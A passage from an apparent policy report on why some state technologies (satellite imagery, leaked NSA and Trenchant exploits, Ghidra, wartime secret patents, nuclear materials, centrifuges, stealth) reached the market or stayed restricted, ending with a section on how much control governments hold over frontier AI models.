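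There is little sign that the spring blackout hindered Iran. CJR found no evidence that Iranian forces had used images from American companies. Iran had its own supply of images, and several news outlets reported that it was also getting images from China and targeting data from Russia. Sam Lair, a researcher at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, thought a two-week delay was enough to prevent targeting and suspected that the indefinite delay had more to do with embarrassment.

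The blackout didn't hide the damage to American bases either. *The Gulf states did not buy imagery independence* (Kelevitch, 2026) describes how *The Washington Post* found 128 satellite images published by Iranian media and checked 109 of them against pictures from a European public programme. The newspaper identified at least 228 damaged structures and pieces of equipment at 15 American sites. Other journalists bought sharp images from the European company Airbus for a few hundred dollars each.

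But these substitutes were slower and less complete than Planet's daily pictures. Benjamin Strick, an investigator who works from public sources, told CJR that independent evidence matters most in the first one to three days after a strike, while the facts are still in dispute. A foreign product can be good enough to defeat a restriction's security purpose but still too slow or incomplete for the people who relied on the original.

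### Why companies comply

The government has never formally used shutter control. In October 2001, at the start of the war in Afghanistan, the Pentagon instead bought all the available imaging time on the only commercial satellite that could photograph the country in detail. In 2026, it asked for limits on commercial imagery.

For the government, a request has advantages over an order. Under the 2020 rule, an order must cover the smallest area and last for the shortest time necessary, and the government cannot issue one for a satellite in the lowest tier. A company that agrees to a request can withhold as much as it likes for as long as it likes. A request also leaves no order to challenge in court, whereas Daniel Bernstein could sue over the rules that stopped him from publishing his encryption program. CJR notes that even an order would be hard for the press to fight, because it would apply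 to a satellite company and not to a newspaper.

Companies have strong financial reasons to agree. Planet's defence and intelligence business grew by more than 50 percent in 2025, faster than any other part of the company. When the White House budget office proposed cutting government purchases of images that year, the industry and its supporters in Congress warned of serious economic damage, according to Breaking Defense's *House Intel committee props up FY26 funding for NRO commercial imagery buys* (2025). None of this proves that officials threatened anyone's contracts, but companies would probably agree without a threat.

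Some members of Congress want firmer control. Payload's *Intel Authorization Act Proposes Limiting Commercial EO Access* reports that the House Intelligence Committee approved a bill that would let the government block the release of sensitive images. The committee also asked the Pentagon and the director of national intelligence to plan controls for the whole industry, especially companies that regularly supply the government.

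Kevin O'Connell, who has led the Commerce Department's space office, objected that China could easily supply images of the same places, according to the Russian-language Israeli report *Коммерческие спутниковые компании ограничивают съемку Ближнего Востока* (NEWSru.co.il, 2026). After the United States cut off Ukraine's access to satellite images in 2025, companies such as Vantor heard from more governments that wanted their own satellites and image supplies. Each government that succeeds reduces the share of the world's images that Washington can withhold by asking American companies.

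## What happens when secret government tools leak?

The US government could keep satellite images off the market in 2026 because a few companies controlled the satellites that took them. A government has no such control over software once an outsider has a copy. When American hacking tools have leaked, criminals and foreign intelligence services have gained the most. Companies could lawfully use Ghidra, a software-analysis program that the NSA had kept inside the government, but only after the agency chose to publish it.

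### Why stolen software is hard to contain

Most of the tools in these cases are exploits, programs that use a flaw in other software to break into a computer or phone. The most valuable are zero-day exploits, which use flaws the software's maker has not yet fixed.

In May 2017 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, compared a theft of NSA exploits to the theft of Tomahawk missiles from the US military. Stolen software is harder to contain than a missile, which the army would notice was missing and the thief could fire only once. Copying a program leaves the original in place, so its owner may not notice the theft for years. Further copies are free to make, so every buyer can become a supplier, and the owner cannot recall any of the copies. The same is true of an AI model's weights, although the files are far larger.

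An intelligence agency that discovers one of its exploits has been stolen can tell the software's maker about the flaw, and the maker can then release a patch. The patch protects everyone who installs it, but it also stops the agency from using the exploit against them, so the agency has to choose between protecting the public and keeping the exploit for spying. Many people install patches late or never, and their computers remain exposed.

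An agency also risks losing an exploit whenever it uses one, because the target may record the attack. In 2019 the security firm Symantec reported that a Chinese hacking group began using versions of NSA tools in March 2016, months before anyone published them. Symantec suggested that the group had rebuilt them from traces of an American attack.

### The Shadow Brokers

In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers posted a set of hacking tools online and tried to auction more. The group's material supposedly came from the NSA, according to *Threat Advisory* (2017) from the Norwegian security firm mnemonic. Other hackers soon improved the tools. *The Shadow Brokers publishing the NSA vulnerabilities (2016)*, by De Tomas Colatin, describes an exploit that worked only on older versions of Cisco's network equipment until someone adapted it for newer ones.

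The auction raised almost nothing, and on April 14, 2017, the group published a collection of Windows exploits for free. Microsoft had patched the most important flaw a month earlier. Former officials told *The Washington Post* that the NSA had used that flaw for more than five years and warned Microsoft only after learning of the theft.

Four weeks after the publication, on May 12, attackers used the exploit to spread WannaCry, a program that locked people's files and demanded payment. Fortune (2017) reported more than 57,000 infections in 99 countries on the first day, with Russia, Ukraine and Taiwan the main targets. In England, WannaCry disrupted about a third of the National Health Service's hospital and other care trusts, and auditors later estimated that the trusts had cancelled more than 19,000 appointments. The United States and Britain blamed North Korea.

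NotPetya followed on June 27. It looked like another ransomware attack, but victims had no way to recover their files. It began in Ukraine and spread to multinational companies, including the shipping firm Maersk, which lost up to $300 million. The White House put the total damage at about $10 billion and blamed the Russian military. The leak can't account for all of the damage, because NotPetya also collected passwords from infected computers and used them to enter others that had Microsoft's patch.

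Nobody has publicly established how the Shadow Brokers got the tools, though accounts of the case often describe an outside theft. Reuters reported in 2016 that investigators were considering whether an NSA operative had carelessly left them on a remote computer. Two people who had worked at the agency, Harold Martin and Nghia Pho, later went to prison for keeping secret material at home, but prosecutors charged neither with supplying the group.

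### The executive who sold exploits to a Russian broker

Peter Williams, an Australian who had worked for his country's signals intelligence agency, was an executive at Trenchant, part of the US defence contractor L3Harris. Trenchant finds flaws in software and sells exploits to the United States and a few close allies. It stored its most sensitive code on a network with no internet connection. Williams had legitimate access to that network and copied code onto a portable drive at the company's offices in Washington and Sydney.

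Zero Day's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold His Employer's Zero-Day Exploits to Russian Buyer Sentenced*, based on court records, reports that Williams contacted Operation Zero, a Russian broker, in April 2022 under the name John Taylor and agreed to sell it an exploit for about $240,000. He signed a separate contract for each later sale, including one for $2 million in December 2023. Some of the money depended on the exploit continuing to work, and in one case he promised at least three months of support at $10,000 a month. Under the contracts, he was to receive more than $4 million in cryptocurrency, but the records confirm only about $1.3 million in payments.

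Trenchant did not learn until October 2024, two and a half years after the first sale, that its tools had reached a foreign broker. It had Williams oversee the internal investigation. The company found no outside intrusion into its network and later fired one of his subordinates, who denied stealing anything. Williams sold another exploit in June 2025, days before he met the FBI to discuss the theft. He confessed that August, when agents confronted him with their evidence.

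Williams pleaded guilty on October 29, 2025, to two counts of stealing trade secrets. On February 24, 2026, a federal judge sentenced him to seven years and three months in prison, according to the Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*. Prosecutors had asked for nine years. The judge also ordered him to forfeit $1.3 million, a house and luxury goods. The court later set restitution at $10 million. Prosecutors had wanted $35 million, a figure they took from Williams's own estimate of what two of the eight tools were worth.

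According to Zero Day, Williams's lawyer argued that the exploits were "commercial products" and not classified government tools. The distinction didn't excuse the theft, but it helps explain why prosecutors relied on trade-secret law. Trenchant already sold the exploits and restricted access to them by choosing its customers. Williams sold them to a buyer that the company and its government clients would never have accepted.

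### Where the stolen exploits went

The US Treasury imposed sanctions on Operation Zero on the day of the sentencing and said that the broker had resold the tools to at least one unauthorised user, whom it did not name. Williams had discovered that a South Korean broker was using code he had written and sold to the Russians, and he later sold Operation Zero at least one more tool. The Atlantic Council's *Mythical Beasts* (2026), a study of the trade in hacking tools, describes such brokers and resellers as essential links between buyers and sellers and identifies their secrecy as a gap in current policy.

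The public record does not show what the buyers of Trenchant's tools did with them. The spread of Coruna, a set of 23 iPhone exploits, is better documented. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) traced it through three sets of users in 2025. In February, Google found a customer of a commercial surveillance company using parts of it. That summer, a suspected Russian espionage group used the same exploits against visitors to Ukrainian websites. By the end of the year, criminals operating from China had put the full kit on fake financial sites to steal cryptocurrency. Google does not know how the kit passed from one group to the next, but suspects a second-hand market.

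Apple had patched all the flaws before Google saw Coruna in use, according to Ars Technica's *Feds take notice of iOS vulnerabilities exploited under mysterious circumstances* (2026). The exploits still worked on phones whose owners had not updated them. In March 2026, the US government ordered its agencies to install three of the patches.

Coruna may have begun as an American government tool, but the evidence is thin. Nextgov's *Potential US-built hacking tools obtained by foreign spies and cybercriminals, research says* (2026) quotes Rocky Cole, a founder of the security firm iVerify, calling an American origin "a good bet, though certainly not a sure bet". The code is professional and has notes in fluent English. It exploits two flaws that were also used in a 2023 hacking campaign that Russian officials blamed on the NSA. But plenty of private firms employ fluent English speakers, and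 different programmers can exploit the same flaw. Google's account of Coruna does not mention Williams or Trenchant, so the kit is weak evidence about what happened to the exploits Williams sold.

### Ghidra, from leaked name to public release

Software companies usually distribute programs in machine code, the numerical instructions a processor follows, which people can barely read. Ghidra translates this code back into something close to what a programmer would have written. Analysts use it to work out what a virus does or find flaws in a product when they don't have its source code. Attackers can also use it to look for flaws, but it does not break into anything by itself.

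The public learned of Ghidra on March 7, 2017, when WikiLeaks began publishing thousands of internal CIA documents, some of which mentioned the program. Joshua Schulte, a former CIA programmer, had taken the documents, and a judge sentenced him to 40 years in prison in 2024 for that and other crimes. WikiLeaks did not publish Ghidra itself, so outsiders knew that the NSA had the program but couldn't use it.

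The NSA released Ghidra almost exactly two years later, on March 5, 2019, at a security conference in San Francisco, and published its full source code the following month. Its licence lets anyone use, change and sell the program. The leading commercial alternative with comparable features cost thousands of dollars, so Ghidra gave students and small firms a tool many of them could not have afforded. Security companies adopted it for everyday work, and outside programmers wrote extensions for it.

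Rob Joyce, a senior NSA official, presented the release of Ghidra as a contribution to the country's cybersecurity. The agency also expected to benefit, because outsiders could improve the program and new recruits would already know how to use it. But unlike Tor, Ghidra had worked for years without outside users.

The leak may have made this decision easier, since Ghidra's existence was already public. But it does not explain the release well. The NSA had published useful software before without a leak. In 2000 it released SELinux, a set of security controls that later became part of Linux and Android, and in 2011 it released Accumulo, a database around which former NSA employees built a company. The CIA documents also described many of that agency's own hacking tools, which the government did not then release to the public. Ghidra's usefulness to defenders better explains why it was released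 and those tools were not.

### Did any of the leaks lead to commercial release?

| Tools | How outsiders got them | Who used them | Government response |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSA exploits | The Shadow Brokers published them in 2016 and 2017 | Foreign attackers, criminals and security firms | Warned Microsoft and later published its rules on disclosing flaws |
| Trenchant's exploits | Williams sold them from 2022 to 2025 | A Russian broker and at least one of its customers | Prosecuted Williams and imposed sanctions on the broker |
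| Ghidra | The NSA published it in 2019 | Security firms, universities and hobbyists | Continued to develop it in public |

The Shadow Brokers' publication created some legitimate business. mnemonic began alerting customers if it found one of the leaked tools on their systems. The security company Rapid7 added a version of the main Windows exploit to its testing software so that clients could check whether an attacker could get in. Most of this work was necessary because of the leak. Criminals also adapted other tools from the collection and sold them on underground forums, according to Fortune.

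Williams's sale led to no known legitimate use that could offset the harm. Because the sale was secret, defenders could not study the exploits as they had studied the Shadow Brokers' collection, and software makers did not know which flaws to patch. A secret sale can therefore be worse for the public than open publication for as long as it stays secret, though publication is more dangerous in the first weeks, when everyone has the exploit and many people have not yet installed the patch.

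A lawful company has little reason to build a product on stolen code, even when the code is easy to find. A leak does not declassify government information, and a contractor can sue over its trade secrets. The United States can also sanction anyone who knowingly benefits from a significant theft of American trade secrets, if the theft seriously threatens national security or the economy. It first used this power against Operation Zero. Ghidra's users have a licence and a public source of updates, and they do not face these legal risks.

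The leaks did affect policy on software flaws. Three days after WannaCry began, the White House homeland security adviser, Tom Bossert, said the United States was "extremely careful" in deciding which flaws to keep secret, but senators introduced a bill that week to write the decision process into law. The bill failed, but in November 2017 the White House published the rules agencies use to weigh a flaw's value for spying against the danger of leaving it unpatched. The public had previously seen only a censored version. The government has since reported that it disclosed 39 zero-day flaws in 2023, but not how many it kept secret.

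## Which state technologies have stayed restricted, and why?

Successful state secrets, including software flaws that the US government keeps to itself, are hard to count, and this distorts most discussion of the subject. GPS, strong encryption and satellite images are familiar because people can now buy or use them, but hardly anyone could cite a device that the government had kept hidden for 50 years. People who generalise from the famous cases will therefore think that restrictions fail more often than they do.

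Nuclear weapons partly avoid this problem, because everyone knows about them and governments have still kept them restricted. After more than 80 years, no company sells them and only nine countries have them. They have stayed restricted less because of secrecy about how they work than because the materials are hard to make and only states could lawfully buy them.

### Counting secret inventions

Patent secrecy orders are one of the few forms of government secrecy that officials count. The Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity*, a table of patent office figures, shows 6,471 orders in force at the end of fiscal year 2024, up from 5,915 four years earlier. The office imposed 356 new orders that year, most of them at the request of the Navy and Air Force, compared with 45 in 2020.

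*Your patent sucks*, a video, gives the latest total as 6,543 orders, for fiscal year 2025. This agrees with the Federation's count for the year before, since *National Security and the Suppression of Invention* (2024), an online article with later updates, reports that officials added 102 orders in 2025 and removed 30.

The total doesn't show how many secrets have survived, because an agency can keep renewing an order after foreign engineers have invented the same thing. Most orders also cover inventions that the government helped pay for (Federation of American Scientists, 2016), many of which it could have classified anyway. The value of released inventions is just as hard to determine. When asked, the patent office had no record of any invention released in 2018 having since become a patent, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

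### The secret patents of the Second World War

In November 1945 the US government released nearly all its secret patent applications at once, including thousands that outsiders had never heard of. They are a much fairer sample than the famous cases. Gross (2022) used them in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* to study the effects of secrecy.

The wartime programme began in July 1940. Patent examiners sent applications that might affect national defence to a special office, where technical staff from four agencies reviewed them. Any one agency could have a secrecy order imposed, but all four had to agree to lift it. By June 1945 the office had issued 11,182 orders. It restricted roughly one in 25 patents filed during the war, compared with about one in 5,000 between 2005 and 2015.

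Gross identified 8,475 of the secret applications in government archives, about three-quarters of the total, and found that 6,353 of them later became patents. The archives also listed about 19,000 applications that officials reviewed but did not restrict, and 13,131 of those became patents. These made a useful comparison group because officials had not chosen at random which applications to restrict. Other inventors later cited the secret patents more than one and a half times as often as typical patents of the same kind and year, which suggests that officials had restricted the important inventions.

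To test whether the secrets had stayed secret, Gross took 1,143 words that first appeared in the titles of patents filed during the war, nearly 100 of them from secret patents. He counted how often the words appeared in other patents and in Google's scanned books. Until 1945, the words from secret patents appeared no more often than the others. Their use then jumped and stayed higher for at least a decade. In the books, words from patents that officials had reviewed but left open showed no such jump.

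This is good evidence that the orders kept inventions from the public. It is little evidence about whether foreign spies obtained them, because spies don't publish what they steal. Other wartime security rules covered many of the same subjects, so the patent orders may not have been the only reason the inventions stayed secret.

The secrecy delayed later inventions. By the time of the release, an application filed in 1940 could have been secret for five years, and one filed in 1945 for only a few months. Among inventors without a government research contract, secret patents from 1945 were nearly 15 percent more likely to be cited later than those from 1940, after Gross adjusted for differences between ordinary patents of those years. Most of the missing citations would have come from inventions made three or four years after the original. The gap then faded, so the orders seem to have suppressed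 a few years of follow-on work without ending whole lines of research. Gross found no such effect for government contractors, who could ask permission to share a secret invention with military suppliers.

The orders also kept products off the market. Gross searched the catalogues of Du Pont, the largest American chemical company, for 572 new chemical terms. About a tenth of the terms from patents that officials had never reviewed appeared in the 1944 and 1946 editions, but almost none of the terms from secret patents did. By 1949 the difference was no longer significant. The orders hurt small firms most. Those with a high share of secret applications and no government contract were more likely to stop patenting in the affected field, and many had not returned to it by 1960.

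The wartime orders therefore worked for a few years, in an emergency, on inventions that the government was willing to release afterward. It kept orders on those it still wanted to restrict. By the end of 1945 fewer than 800 orders remained, most of them on nuclear energy.

### The state monopoly on nuclear technology

Physicists tried to restrict nuclear research themselves before the government took control. Leo Szilard, who foresaw the atomic bomb, urged colleagues not to publish work on splitting atoms. His efforts had limited or ambiguous success, according to a study by Katja Grace cited in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025).

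The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 replaced voluntary restraint with a government monopoly. It created a civilian Atomic Energy Commission, which owned the country's fissionable material (the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a nuclear chain reaction) and nearly all the plants that made it. Companies could work on nuclear energy only as the commission's contractors, and nobody could patent an atomic weapon.

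The act also created a new category of secrets called restricted data, which covered all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material, or using that material to generate power, unless the commission decided that publication was safe. Unlike ordinary classified information, restricted data did not have to come from or belong to the government, so a professor who worked out a weapon principle alone, with no government money, could be breaking the law by publishing it. The U.S. House of Representatives' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980) includes a history of this idea, known as "born classified".

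Congress opened civilian nuclear power to companies in the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. Britain and the Soviet Union were building power reactors, and President Eisenhower had promised in December 1953 to share peaceful nuclear technology with other countries. The act let companies own reactors under licence, patent civilian inventions and apply for permits to see restricted data. These permits still exist, and under current federal regulations (eCFR), the Energy Department gives up any claim to inventions that permit holders make using the data.

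The government had to coax companies into nuclear power, unlike the internet providers that later fought to enter their market. Coal was cheap, and electricity companies feared the cost of an accident. The first full-scale American nuclear power station opened in 1957 at Shippingport, Pennsylvania. The government owned its reactor, which the Navy's reactor programme had developed. Also in 1957, Congress capped what companies would have to pay after an accident.

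### Separating reactor fuel from bomb material

Civilian reactors and nuclear weapons can both use uranium, but at different levels of enrichment. Natural uranium is about 0.7 percent uranium-235, the kind that readily sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors need fuel with 3 to 5 percent, while weapons typically use about 90 percent. Ordinary reactor fuel cannot make a nuclear explosion, so the government could release reactors and their fuel while keeping weapon design and highly enriched uranium restricted.

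The restriction is weaker than those percentages suggest, because a country that can make reactor fuel has already done most of the work of enriching uranium to close to 90 percent. Of every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, 7 are uranium-235. If an enrichment plant removed 825 of the others, the 7 would make up 4 percent of the remaining 175. To get close to 90 percent, the plant would have to remove only another 167.

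Governments also exported civilian nuclear technology that could be used to make weapons. The United States exported highly enriched uranium as fuel for foreign research reactors and later spent decades getting it back. India made the plutonium for its first nuclear test, in 1974, in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes.

Officials still closely guard the uranium enrichment process. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *ITER Technical Data* (2025), a set of contract terms, lets suppliers use most of the data they produce for their own purposes, but not data on the government's uranium enrichment technology.

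### The *Progressive* case

In 1979 the US government tried to stop a magazine from publishing restricted data that the government had never given to the author. Howard Morland, a freelance journalist, had worked out the basic principle of the hydrogen bomb from public sources, interviews and tours of weapons factories. *The Progressive*, a small political magazine in Wisconsin, planned to print his article, but in March a federal judge, Robert Warren, blocked it. Warren accepted that the article was not a do-it-yourself guide but thought it might help a medium-sized country build a hydrogen bomb sooner.

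While the magazine appealed, its supporters found that the government had accidentally left reports on hydrogen bombs on the open shelves of a library at Los Alamos, the laboratory that had designed the first atomic bombs. In September a newspaper in Madison printed a letter by Charles Hansen, a computer programmer, that contained much of the information in Morland's article. The government dropped the case, and *The Progressive* published the article in November.

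No higher court ruled on whether the government can restrict an idea that a private citizen works out independently. As with Daniel Bernstein's encryption program, officials dropped the restriction before a final ruling could go against them. But hydrogen bombs remained rare, because a weapons programme needs much more than a general principle. There is no sign that the article helped any country build a bomb.

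### KMS Fusion

KMS Fusion, a Michigan company, managed to enter laser fusion, a field that the government considered its own. In this process, powerful lasers heat and compress a pellet of hydrogen fuel until atoms join and release energy, which the company hoped to use to generate electricity. Government laboratories kept much of their laser fusion work secret because it had much in common with hydrogen bombs.

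Keith Brueckner, a physicist who had worked at Los Alamos, brought the idea to KMS. According to Scienceline, a science news site, the Atomic Energy Commission asked him to attend a Soviet fusion conference in 1968. He returned enthusiastic about lasers, but the commission was not interested, so he got money from the Defense Department for theoretical studies. When his computer simulations looked promising, he approached Keeve "Kip" Siegel, a physics professor turned entrepreneur.

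Brueckner was already doing classified consulting for Siegel's company, KMS, as he recalled in an interview for the American Institute of Physics. KMS tried to patent his ideas, which brought it into conflict with the commission, whose approval it needed to continue. Officials were uneasy. In a memo titled *Classification of Laser Induced Thermonuclear Explosives*, Haussman (1970) noted that people in "pursuit of the dollar" wanted to do unclassified fusion research, and concluded that the country's policy on nuclear explosives left almost no room for such research.

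The commission let KMS proceed, and in 1974 the company announced that it had produced fusion by compressing a pellet with lasers. In January 1975 an advisory panel urged the government to let industry, universities and electricity companies take part in laser fusion, according to *Special Atomic Energy Commission*, a page from the University of Rochester's laser laboratory. Siegel had a stroke while defending the research before Congress and died that March, according to the biography *Kip Siegel*. The company eventually collapsed, having achieved much less than Brueckner promised.

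KMS had more effect on secrecy than on the electricity market. Inverse reports that Brueckner's patent applications led the government to declassify early laser fusion work from Livermore, a weapons laboratory. Much of the field stayed secret for another two decades. In December 1993 the Energy Department decided to release more of it, which gave researchers in Japan, Germany and elsewhere their first detailed look at Livermore's experiments (*Veil of Secrecy is Lifted from Parts of Livermore's Laser Fusion Program*, Physics Today, 1994).

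By April 2026, Livermore had given Inertia Enterprises access to nearly 200 fusion patents and was letting the company's engineers work alongside its scientists, according to Machine Herald (2026). Investors now had a better reason to pay for the technology because in December 2022 Livermore had produced more fusion energy than its lasers delivered to the fuel.

KMS is poor evidence that outsiders can break a nuclear monopoly, because Brueckner was an insider with a security clearance and the company needed official permission. But it shows how someone who has worked on a secret programme can create commercial demand for it. The government has also restricted other private nuclear work. In 2001 it classified SILEX, a laser method of enriching uranium that an Australian company had developed. Energy Department officials told the Federation of American Scientists that they recalled at least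 two other cases, including KMS.

### Why the plans were not enough

In June 1945, before anyone had tested an atomic bomb, Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave a Soviet courier a description and detailed diagram of the plutonium bomb (MacKenzie, *Knowing Machines*, 1996). The Soviet Union took four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to build the original.

MacKenzie, a sociologist, and Graham Spinardi argued in a 1995 article that nuclear weapons have stayed restricted partly because building them requires tacit knowledge, or skill that people cannot fully write down. *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, their summary for *The Independent*, compares this to riding a bicycle, which nobody learns from a list of instructions. Los Alamos had expected to design the bomb with a small staff but ended up needing several thousand people, many of them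 working on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated.

The Soviet case does not show how much skill mattered apart from materials, because the country also had to build a plutonium industry after a devastating war. Britain is a somewhat better test. Several British scientists had worked on the American bomb, but the 1946 act cut Britain off from further help. British engineers also tried to copy the plutonium bomb, but they took longer than the Americans had and ended up with a different design.

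*Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, an article by Dennis in the CIA's journal, gives two examples of how access to materials and designs may not be enough to build a bomb quickly. When the United States opened Livermore in 1952, its designers had the materials they needed and access to everything Los Alamos had written down. Their first two tests still failed, and one explosion was too weak to knock down the tower that held the device. They were trying out unfamiliar materials and methods, so they might have done better by copying an existing design. But according to news reports Dennis cites, China gave Pakistan a bomb design and enough enriched uranium for two weapons in 1982, and this apparently did little to speed up Pakistan's programme.

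Experienced designers were scarce even in the United States. Dennis writes that the laboratories needed about 10 years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into a good weapons designer and had only about 50 at the height of the Cold War. Computer simulations helped, but designers insisted to MacKenzie and Spinardi that the work still needed human judgement.

In a 1960s experiment, however, Livermore asked three young physicists with no knowledge of weapons to design an atomic bomb from public information. They could propose tests in writing, and anonymous experts would calculate the results (Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb*). Within about three years they produced a design the laboratory considered workable. But they did not have to make plutonium or build anything, so the experiment mainly shows that keeping the design secret offered little protection by itself. MacKenzie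 and Spinardi also accept that people willing to take shortcuts might assemble a crude device fairly quickly if they had the material.

Dennis concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge makes a weapons programme slower, costlier and more likely to fail early, but probably does not stop it. Tacit knowledge also becomes less of a barrier when manufacturers build the skill into equipment. In the early years of PCR, a method of copying DNA, a laboratory needed a technician with "golden hands", but laboratories now buy a machine to do the work.

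Materials remained an obstacle for longer. Producing enough uranium or plutonium for a bomb took enormous plants, including a wartime building at Oak Ridge whose two wings were each about half a mile long. Such plants are expensive, and other governments can usually find them. Even South Africa's small, covert weapons programme was well known to American intelligence, according to MacKenzie and Spinardi. Advanced AI has a physical bottleneck too. Its developers need thousands of specialised chips, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025).

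There was also no commercial pressure for release. A company that made parts for nuclear weapons would have committed a serious crime by selling them to anyone but its own government. Unlike the satellite and software companies, it had no reason to lobby for a wider market.

### Centrifuges

Centrifuges weakened both the material and the commercial obstacles. A centrifuge spins uranium gas so fast that the heavier uranium-238 collects near the wall, and engineers pass the gas through many machines in turn to enrich it. A centrifuge plant uses a small fraction of the electricity that the wartime method needed and can be small enough to hide underground.

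The United States never had a monopoly on centrifuges for enriching uranium. The Soviet Union developed a practical centrifuge after the war with the help of captured German and Austrian scientists. One of them, Gernot Zippe, returned to the West in 1956 and rebuilt the machine at the University of Virginia. In 1960 the US government persuaded West Germany and the Netherlands to classify their research. But power companies needed enriched uranium, and in 1970 those two countries and Britain agreed to set up URENCO, a business to make it with centrifuges.

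Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani engineer, worked for one of URENCO's Dutch subcontractors. He left for Pakistan in 1975 with centrifuge designs and the names of companies that made the parts. Pakistan used them to enrich uranium for weapons, and Khan's network later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

Fewer than 20 countries can enrich uranium today, so restriction has failed only partly. Dennis says Khan apparently promised Libya a complete, ready-to-use system, but Libya gave up its programme in 2003 without a working plant. Pakistan and Iran, which did learn to enrich uranium, had more engineers and persisted for many years. A leaked design was far more useful to a country that could already do much of the work.

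### Stealth aircraft and quiet submarines

If scarce materials, scarce skills and a lack of civilian buyers kept nuclear weapons restricted, they should help restrict other military technologies too. Stealth aircraft, whose shapes and coatings reflect little radar energy back to an enemy, are one test of this. Lockheed designed the F-117 stealth attack aircraft using equations that the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev had published openly in 1962. It first flew in 1981, but the Pentagon did not acknowledge it until 1988.

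Airlines have no use for stealth, since they want air traffic controllers to see their aircraft. The military has therefore been almost the only customer, and suppliers have little power over it. In a 2013 opinion article that the Federation of American Scientists quoted, the founder of a carbon-fibre company complained that the Air Force had taken the company's stealth technology and used secrecy to avoid paying.

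Stealth technology has stayed out of the commercial market, but other countries have developed it since the United States did. Russia first flew its own stealth fighter in 2010 and China in 2011, about 30 years after the F-117 first flew. Espionage helped them. In 2011 an American judge sentenced Noshir Gowadia, an engineer who had worked on the B-2 bomber, to 32 years in prison for crimes that included helping China design a stealthy missile exhaust. But China also needed decades of investment in engines, materials and factories.

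Navies make submarines quieter with smoother propellers and by mounting machinery so that its vibrations do not reach the hull. Few civilian ships need to be nearly as quiet, but many industries want the precise milling machines that make the parts. In the early 1980s a subsidiary of Toshiba and the Norwegian company Kongsberg broke export controls by selling the Soviet Union machines that could shape quieter propellers. The sale explains only part of the improvement in Soviet submarines, which were already becoming quieter. John Walker, a spy in the US Navy, had also helped the Soviets learn how easily the Americans could track them. Even so, the case shows that a state can keep a military product off the market and still lose control of the equipment needed to make it.

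### Comparing the technologies

Across these cases, civilian demand best explains which technologies reached the market, while physical bottlenecks better explain which ones other states struggled to obtain. Nuclear reactors became commercial despite a serious bottleneck, because governments wanted companies to build them and could keep the most dangerous material separate. Hacking tools had no bottleneck and spread quickly, but most buyers had no lawful use for them. The sample is small and leaves out any technology that a government has hidden completely.

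| Technology and outcome | Copyability | Physical bottleneck | Civilian demand | Rival suppliers | Separable weaker version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate GPS: released | Easy to correct the error, hard to copy the satellites | Satellites | Very high | Russia, then Europe and China | Yes, but users removed the error |
| Internet: released | Easy, since engineers published the methods | Lines and switches that companies could buy | Very high | Private networks | No |
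| Strong encryption: released | Very easy | None | High | Hundreds of foreign companies | Yes, but short keys were insecure |
| Sharp satellite images: mostly released | Easy to copy images, hard to copy satellites | Satellites and launches | High | France and Russia, then many others | Yes, through blurring or delay |
| Hacking tools: leaked | Very easy | None | Low among lawful users | Brokers and other states | No |
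| Nuclear reactors: released under licence | Moderate | Fuel and large components | High once governments gave support | Britain, Canada, France and the Soviet Union | Yes, reactors that use low-enriched fuel |
| Centrifuges: partly contained | Hard | Special materials and precise parts | Moderate, from power companies | URENCO and Russia, then Khan's network | No, the same machines can make bomb material |
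| Nuclear weapons: restricted | Easy in principle, hard in practice | Highly enriched uranium or plutonium | None | No lawful sellers | No |
| Stealth aircraft: restricted, but rivals built their own | Hard | Materials, factories and test sites | Almost none | Russia and China | Little |
| Submarine quieting: restricted, but rivals improved | Hard | Shipyards and precise machine tools | Low | Other navies' suppliers | Little |

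## How much control do governments have over advanced AI today?

Governments owned the nuclear weapons, stealth aircraft and navigation satellites that they restricted, because they had built them or paid contractors to. By contrast, private companies build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, mostly with investors' money. No government is known to have built one. But the US government runs commercial models on its classified networks, and in June 2026 it made the AI company Anthropic take two models off the market within hours. It lifted that restriction 18 days later, then drew up but refused to publish a framework for reviewing new models.

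### Three forms of government-held AI

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model. A government-held AI is an advanced AI whose weights and use a state controls, whoever built it. It could take three forms:

- A state-run project: the government trains the model in its own programme, as it designed the atomic bomb at Los Alamos, and owns the weights from the start.
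- Private laboratories under state direction: companies keep their owners and staff, but officials decide what they train, how they guard it and who may use it.
- A classified version of a commercial model: a company installs a copy of its model on a secret government network, often with changes, and keeps the original.

Only the classified version clearly existed in late 2026. In January 2025, OpenAI agreed to install one of its models on a supercomputer at Los Alamos for the three US nuclear weapons laboratories. That June, Anthropic announced versions of its Claude models for national security agencies working on classified networks. On June 5, 2026, the president directed officials in a memorandum to make the most advanced models widely available to national security staff, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

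When agencies use a company's AI model for classified work, the main secrets are the data they give the model and what they ask it to do. The company still has the weights and can sell much the same model to anyone. To keep a capability to itself, the government would have to stop the company from selling it to others.

The closest American equivalent to a state-run project is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump ordered the Energy Department to start in November 2025. The order compares its urgency to that of the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb. But the mission aims to speed up scientific research by connecting the national laboratories' supercomputers and data, and it relies on AI companies as partners. Public institutions in Abu Dhabi and Switzerland have trained their own general-purpose models, but these were weaker than the leading commercial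 ones, and the institutions published the weights.

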